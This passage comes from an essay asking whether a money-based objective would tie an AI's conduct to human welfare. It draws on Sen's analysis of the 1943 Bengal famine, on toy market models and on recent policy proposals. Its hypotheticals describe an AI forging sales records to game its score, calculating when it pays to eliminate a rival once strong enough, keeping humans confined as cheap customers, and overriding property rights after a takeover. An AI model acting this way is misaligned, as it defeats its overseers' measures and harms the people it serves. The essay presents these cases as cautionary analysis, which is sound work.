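| Payment to everyone from a tax on rent | 100% | 1 | 2 |
| Food subsidy from a tax on rent | 75% | 1 | 2.5 |
| No policy, half the labour per unit of crop | 50% | None survive | 3 |

Total output is 1.5 per head of the original population in every row, so an official who looked only at the harvest would see no difference between them.

### Bengal in 1943

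The Indian economist Amartya Sen argued that real famines can work in a similar way. Sen (1981), in *Ingredients of Famine Analysis*, finds that they often happen without any significant fall in the food supply per head. What matters is each person's entitlement, meaning the food they can legally obtain by growing it, buying it or claiming it from the state. For someone who lives by selling one thing, Sen (1981), in *Poverty and Famines*, writes the most food they can get as

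F = q × p / p_f,

where q is the amount they can sell, p is its price and p_f is the price of food. A labourer can starve because there is no work, which lowers q, or because wages fall behind the price of rice, which lowers p / p_f. A peasant who eats home-grown rice is safe from the second danger.

Sen's main case is the Bengal famine of 1943. The official inquiry put the deaths at about 1.5 million, but Sen calculates that its own method gives about 3 million. In Calcutta, the wholesale price of rice rose from 13 or 14 rupees a maund (about 82 pounds) in December 1942 to 37 in August 1943. In Birbhum district, a day's unskilled farm work paid for about 2.6 seers of rice (a little over 5 pounds) in December 1941, but only about 0.6 seers in May 1943. Daily pay had risen by 35%, but rice cost more than five times as much. By that summer, the fee for a haircut bought less than a fifth of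 the rice it used to, partly because hungry villagers gave up luxuries such as haircuts.

The victims were mostly the people this account would predict. In a survey of villages, 9.6% of fishing families and 4.6% of farm labourers' families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 1.3% of peasants' and sharecroppers' families. Fishing families had fewer fish to sell, because the government had removed many boats to keep them from the Japanese in case of an invasion, and the price of fish fell relative to rice.

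Sen calls the Bengal famine of 1943 a "boom famine". The government was spending heavily on the war, largely with newly printed money, and people with war-related incomes bid up the price of rice. Schemes in Calcutta guaranteed food to more than a million employees and their dependants. Rural labourers had to compete with these buyers on wages that had risen far less than the price of rice.

During the Bengal famine, officials bought rice in the districts for Calcutta and provinces banned grain exports to each other, so Bengal was not a perfect market. The famine is good evidence that purchasing power affects who eats in a crisis, but weaker evidence that competition alone would have starved anybody.

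### How much rice was there?

The main challenge to Sen is over the size of the harvest. By his figures, the rice supply in 1943 was only 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% above 1941, when there was no famine. With wheat included, the supply per head was still about 9% above 1941. *The causes of famine* (1986) calls the underlying statistics unreliable. In a 2011 exchange in the *New York Review of Books*, the historian Mark Tauger argued that they were mainly forecasts made before the harvest, and that a fungus called brown spot then ruined much of the crop.

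Sen replied that he had used the inquiry's corrected figures, and that the biologists Tauger cited had no totals for the whole province. But the corrections Sen describes were to the area planted, and the yield per acre was still an official's estimate of how the season compared with a normal one. Sen also cites a separate study that found higher yields than in 1940–41. Neither side has measurements of the harvest, so the size of the shortfall remains uncertain.

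Ó Gráda (2010), in *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'*, concludes that there was a real shortage of food in the Bengal famine of 1943. Sen had argued that speculative hoarding played a large part, but officials who searched Bengal for hidden rice that summer found little. In Calcutta, 2,850 officers visited 250,000 homes and businesses in two days and found about a month's food for the city. Ó Gráda thinks Bengal could have coped with the shortfall in peacetime, and mainly blames the British war cabinet, which knew of the shortage and would not divert enough ships to bring grain.

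Purchasing power still matters during a shortage. If a flood took a fifteenth of the land in the farming model, output would fall from 1.5 to 1.4 per head, still enough for everyone, but the share who survived would fall from 75% to 70%. Ó Gráda also compared 24 districts and found that the fall in farm output did not explain where deaths rose most, which he sees as some support for Sen's approach.

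Giving hungry people money can lead traders to bring them food. In *Hunger and Public Action*, Dreze and Sen count this market response to income support among the things that can prevent famine. The traders don't have to care about the hungry if their customers can pay.

### Customers who can pay

Suppose the trustees' AI takes a 1% commission on all the food in the farming economy. It gets 0.015 units of crop per head whether a quarter of the people die or the state's payment keeps everyone alive. So it has no reason to support the payment, and if it owned land it would have a reason to oppose the tax.

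Line 3 of the self-limitation argument, that the agent needs people whose demand counts, may be true of an AI that faces human buyers who really set prices. But those buyers are the people with money, who may be only part of the population. The rest can lose their influence even if no machine buyers outbid them and no seller reshapes their wants. People who can still buy may also fare badly. The landless survivors buy a sixth of all the food sold, yet they eat just enough to stay alive.

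A seller may gain while its poorest customers disappear. Rice in Calcutta sold for about five times as much in August 1943 as in December 1941, while the cost of living in three northern Indian cities a little more than doubled between January 1942 and January 1944. A trader who sold the same amount of rice in both years could probably have bought about twice as much with the proceeds in 1943, the year of the famine.

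## Market features that would tie a money objective to human welfare

To rule out the ways in which the self-limitation argument has failed so far, a market and the AI's score would need at least six features:

- Only spending by humans raises the score.
- The AI can't write prices or the record of its score.
- It can't reshape what people want.
- People's budgets come from income or property that it doesn't control.
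- People can refuse to buy from it and can buy from somebody else.
- The score is purchasing power, not a nominal sum of money.

We can test whether the argument needs all six features by removing one at a time and looking for a market where the other five are present but people fare badly.

### Removing one feature at a time

Suppose first that spending by machines also counts towards the AI's objective. The trustees' AI owns 100 fields, which farmers would rent for 10 a day each and a machine-run data centre would rent for 15. The AI chooses the data centre and earns 500 a day more, while the town loses food. A rule that only human spending counts would prevent this, but it would need careful wording, because a machine could pay a person to do its shopping. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) mentions a similar possibility,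 that a powerful AI might operate through human "puppets".

If the AI could write the record of its score, it could enter fake purchases under the names of human buyers. It might then close its bakery, which feeds 4,000 of the town's 10,000 people, and fill the building with computers. The residents would still have their money, but the other bakeries can feed only 6,000. Control over prices alone is less dangerous, because prices set by a controller can still follow demand, as those set by Lange's planning board would have done.

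The painkiller OxyContin shows what can happen when a seller can change what buyers want. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* describes how Purdue Pharma marketed the drug by playing down the risk of addiction. Over the next two decades, opioid overdoses of all kinds killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. Consultants at McKinsey proposed paying distributors a rebate each time a patient overdosed on a drug they had sold. Addiction kept demand high without any need for price-fixing or forged sales.

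An AI that controls people's budgets may lose nothing by letting them go hungry. For example, it might run the only salt mine in a valley, sell the salt to households abroad, and pay its miners 10 a day. When machines can do the work for 8, it dismisses the miners. The valley's shops still compete for customers, but the miners have nothing to spend. Even if the miners used to shop at the AI's own store, losing their custom doesn't hurt it, because they were spending wages it had paid them.

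An independent income is little help to people who can't buy elsewhere. If each resident of the town earns 100 a week and needs 60 for food and rent, an AI that owns the only well can charge 40 a week for water. A rival who delivered water for 5 would leave each resident 35 a week better off.

Finally, suppose the AI is scored on its nominal takings, and the government prints so much money that prices and wages rise tenfold while pensions stay the same. The AI's bakery used to sell 10,000 loaves a day at 2 each. It now sells 6,000 at 20, because pensioners can no longer afford bread. Its takings rise from 20,000 to 120,000, although that money buys 40% less than the old takings did. The AI would welcome the inflation and might campaign for more of it.

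An AI scored on purchasing power can gain from its customers' poverty if the fund already holds a large balance, because a slump that halves prices doubles what that balance can buy. To prevent this, the score should count each payment as the goods it could buy at the time of the sale.

| Feature removed | How people come to fare badly | Do their wants still move prices? |
|---|---|---|
| Only human spending counts | Machines outbid farmers for land | Yes, but less as machines grow richer |
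| The AI can't write prices or its record | It invents sales and stops baking | Yes, at the other bakeries |
| It can't reshape wants | Buyers become addicted | Yes, but the seller shaped those wants |
| It doesn't control budgets | Miners lose their only income | Not once their money is gone |
| People can go elsewhere | Water takes all their spare income | Only downwards, because they can't pay more |
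| The score is purchasing power | Inflation impoverishes pensioners | Yes, for people who can still pay |

In most of these markets, people really do set prices and still fare badly. The examples show that each feature is needed to guarantee people's welfare, but a market without one won't necessarily harm people. Many real markets with plenty of advertising serve their customers quite well.

### Would all six be enough?

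With all six features in place, the AI has to earn real money from people who are free to refuse, but the features don't determine how much money each person has. Suppose 100 residents have 1,000 a day to spend and the other 9,900 have 1 a day. Winning a tenth of the rich residents' money brings in 10,000 a day, more than the 9,900 the AI could get by winning all of the poor residents' money. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a similar criticism of markets in general.

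The AI could also harm people who aren't its customers. Suppose its bakery can save 2 a loaf by burning a dirtier fuel, which does 5 worth of harm to a village downwind. If the villagers buy their bread elsewhere, the AI has no reason to avoid the dirtier fuel. The standard theorem that competitive markets are Pareto efficient doesn't cover such cases, because it assumes that trades have no unpriced effects on others (*Post-AGI Economies*, 2026).

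Some valuable things are never sold. If 1,000 people meet in the town square every evening and each values it at 3 a day, the square is worth 3,000 a day to them, but nobody pays to sit there. If shops on the site would earn 1,000 a day, the AI has a reason to build them. Friendship and care within families earn the AI nothing either, so it has no reason to protect them unless they affect sales.

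People who are not yet born have no money, so they can influence the AI only as future customers. A patient AI would take some account of them. But if it can invest at 5% a year, its money will grow to about 11.5 times the original amount in fifty years. It would leave water in the ground for the next generation only if they would pay at least that many times what today's buyers would.

The trustees could add a rule for each of these cases, such as a charge for emitting smoke or a minimum income for everyone. But each rule would protect people directly, so their safety would depend less and less on the AI's desire for money.

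### An agent too weak to change the market

The self-limitation argument is most convincing for an AI that can't change any of the six features. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* compares car parts in the Soviet Union and the United States. An American professor visiting the Soviet Union in 1989 noticed that local cars had no windscreen wipers, because thieves took them and replacements were hard to find. American shop managers are no kinder or wiser than Soviet planners, but they stock plenty of wipers because drivers will pay for them.

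An AI that ran one bakery among many would be in much the same position. It couldn't print money or stop customers from going to a rival, so it would have to bake bread that people wanted. Its instructions wouldn't need to mention the six features, because the market would already supply most of them. This supports the argument, and it applies to the AI shopkeepers that companies have tested so far. But it implies only that such an AI would treat people the way ordinary firms, including Purdue, have treated them.

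### Why strength changes the incentive

These features last because people maintain them. Courts punish fraud, competitors stay open, and workers and voters can withhold things that companies and governments need. Firms already push against these limits. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing public policy and public attitudes. The official most responsible for approving OxyContin later went to work for Purdue.

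Suppose the AI with the well does have a rival who delivers water for 5 a week. If it could get rid of the rival, it could charge each of the 10,000 residents 35 a week more, which comes to 18.2 million a year. Let p be the chance of success, G the gain, L the penalty for failure and C the cost of trying. The attempt pays if

p × G − (1 − p) × L > C.

With G at 18.2 million, L at 20 million and C at 1 million, the attempt is profitable on average when p is above about 55%. An AI with a 10% chance of success would therefore leave the rival alone, but one with the same goal and a 60% chance would make the attempt. This makes a weak agent's good conduct poor evidence of what a stronger one would do.

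Several strong AIs might preserve competition for a while by restraining each other, since each would lose if another took over the market. But they would have no similar reason to protect their customers' incomes, and they might collude, as simpler pricing programs have.

People's bargaining power could also weaken without any AI attacking it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that democratic institutions rest partly on capital and labour needing each other. Advanced economies built welfare states after the industrial revolution to stave off socialist revolution. Elites who no longer needed workers or soldiers would have little reason to support a basic income. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic. Kulveit and colleagues see a partial precedent in states funded by oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens because they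 don't need to tax them.

### The cheapest customer

An AI that could remove the six features could also choose its customers. Suppose the town's AI controls the town's mint, so it can give buyers any budget, and it is scored on total recorded sales. Keeping a resident free and healthy takes 60 a day in real resources, while keeping one alive in confinement takes 20.

| Customers | Spending by each per day | Recorded sales per day | Cost of upkeep per day |
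|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 free and healthy people | 100 | 1 million | 600,000 |
| 10,000 people in confinement | 100 | 1 million | 200,000 |
| 100 people in confinement | 10,000 | 1 million | 2,000 |
| Simulated buyers | Any amount | 1 million | Almost nothing |

Counting only human spending would exclude the simulated buyers, but the AI would still prefer 100 prisoners to 10,000 free people. If the AI were scored on purchasing power instead, even the prisoners would be a waste, because getting back its own tokens wouldn't help it buy anything.

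*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, makes a more general argument. Its example is an AI that values symmetry. People are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more so. Even if it had an odd taste that only humans could satisfy, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using few resources than to let everyone alive today live freely.

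The supplement compares this with farming. Nobody has found a more efficient way to make eggs than keeping hens, yet many farms keep them in miserable conditions, and breeders have replaced older kinds with ones that lay faster. The pressure to treat hens better comes from people who care about hens, not from a desire for eggs. Cattle may not even stay useful, since several startups are trying to make beef without them.

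One objection is that people, unlike farmed hens, can support themselves. A free population grows its own food, so the 600,000 in the table might cost the AI nothing, while prisoners would need guards. But the AI would still forgo what it could earn from the land and energy that people use. If a resident's share of the fields could earn 15 a day in another use and the AI makes only 10 a day from her, it would gain by taking the fields. As long as people are productive enough, the AI can earn more by leaving them alone, as the patient AI does in Thompson's model.

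Another objection is that keeping people well might be very cheap. If the economy grew a thousandfold, a thousandth of its output would give everyone alive today their present standard of living. But an AI that only maximises money would still try to keep that thousandth. The low cost matters more if the AI, or whoever controls it, cares about people at least a little.

The supplement's argument also depends on how capable the AI is. An AI that can't rearrange atoms might need people for a long time, though the supplement doesn't estimate how long. The trustees could avoid the problem by counting only money that flourishing people spend freely. Helping people flourish would then be the easiest way for the AI to raise its score, because only their money would count. But the trustees would have to define flourishing and stop the AI from tampering with the measurement, which they had hoped to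 avoid by choosing a simple money objective.

### Proposals to protect the features

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would help protect one or more of these features, although most have other aims. Some concern ownership. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from owning property, including financial accounts, and from serving as company directors or managers. Any assets an AI generated would belong to the person responsible for the AI. The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page.

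Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises such laws for having no expiry date and no procedure for considering new scientific evidence. It lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor has signed it.

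A ban on AI ownership would stop the trustees' AI from holding the fund in its own name, but a machine-run company with human shareholders could still trade only with other machine-run companies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests that human owners would resist if an AI used their company's assets for its own purposes. That is reasonable, but their resistance offers no protection when they and the AI both want to make as much money as possible.

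Other proposals would give people an income that doesn't depend on work. In the model that Growiec and colleagues use, once AI can do every essential task, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of physical capital, such as chips and robots. A tax on AI services would then raise little. They favour a basic income funded by taxes on capital, or "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a right to a share of the income from capital. People must not be able to sell these rights, or inequality would return. The same rule would have stopped the mine owner from trading a mine for a lifetime's bread.

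In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest American AI companies for a public fund. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5% dividend would pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year, which is only about $20 a week but could grow with the companies. A public commission would use the fund's voting shares to block harmful decisions. Congressional researchers warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). OpenAI has also suggested a public wealth fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026).

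Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution can shift the problem from the economy to the state. If a government is funded by AI profits and provides most people's income, it would no longer need their taxes and would control how much they have to spend.

Recent laws that restrict techniques for shaping what people want mainly protect children. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that New York will ban a dozen kinds of companion-chatbot features for under-18s from January 2027. California has banned addictive social media features for under-16s. Companies could still use the same techniques on adults.

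Carvalho recommends competition policy to protect prices and people's alternatives. Ohio is considering a ban on using AI to coordinate retail prices and rents among competitors, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*. Such a ban could preserve competition between sellers, but it would not help people who had no money.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes an AI intermediary that would bargain for a large group of consumers and pay suppliers according to how much they helped those consumers flourish by the consumers' own values. Governments could also tax economic activity more heavily if it was detached from human interests. Paying suppliers this way addresses the gap between paying for something and benefiting from it, but it would give them a strong reason to manipulate the measurements. The proposal also leaves open how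 consumers could get large AI companies to accept such contracts.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on AI ownership and progressive taxes on AI revenue, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps. The more value is lost under such rules, the more companies gain by evading them, and countries that adopt them may fall behind countries that don't. Growiec and colleagues assume in their policy analysis that humans avoid an AI takeover. They write that if a sufficiently capable AI chose to ignore human property rights, it could set people's incomes as it pleased, potentially at zero.
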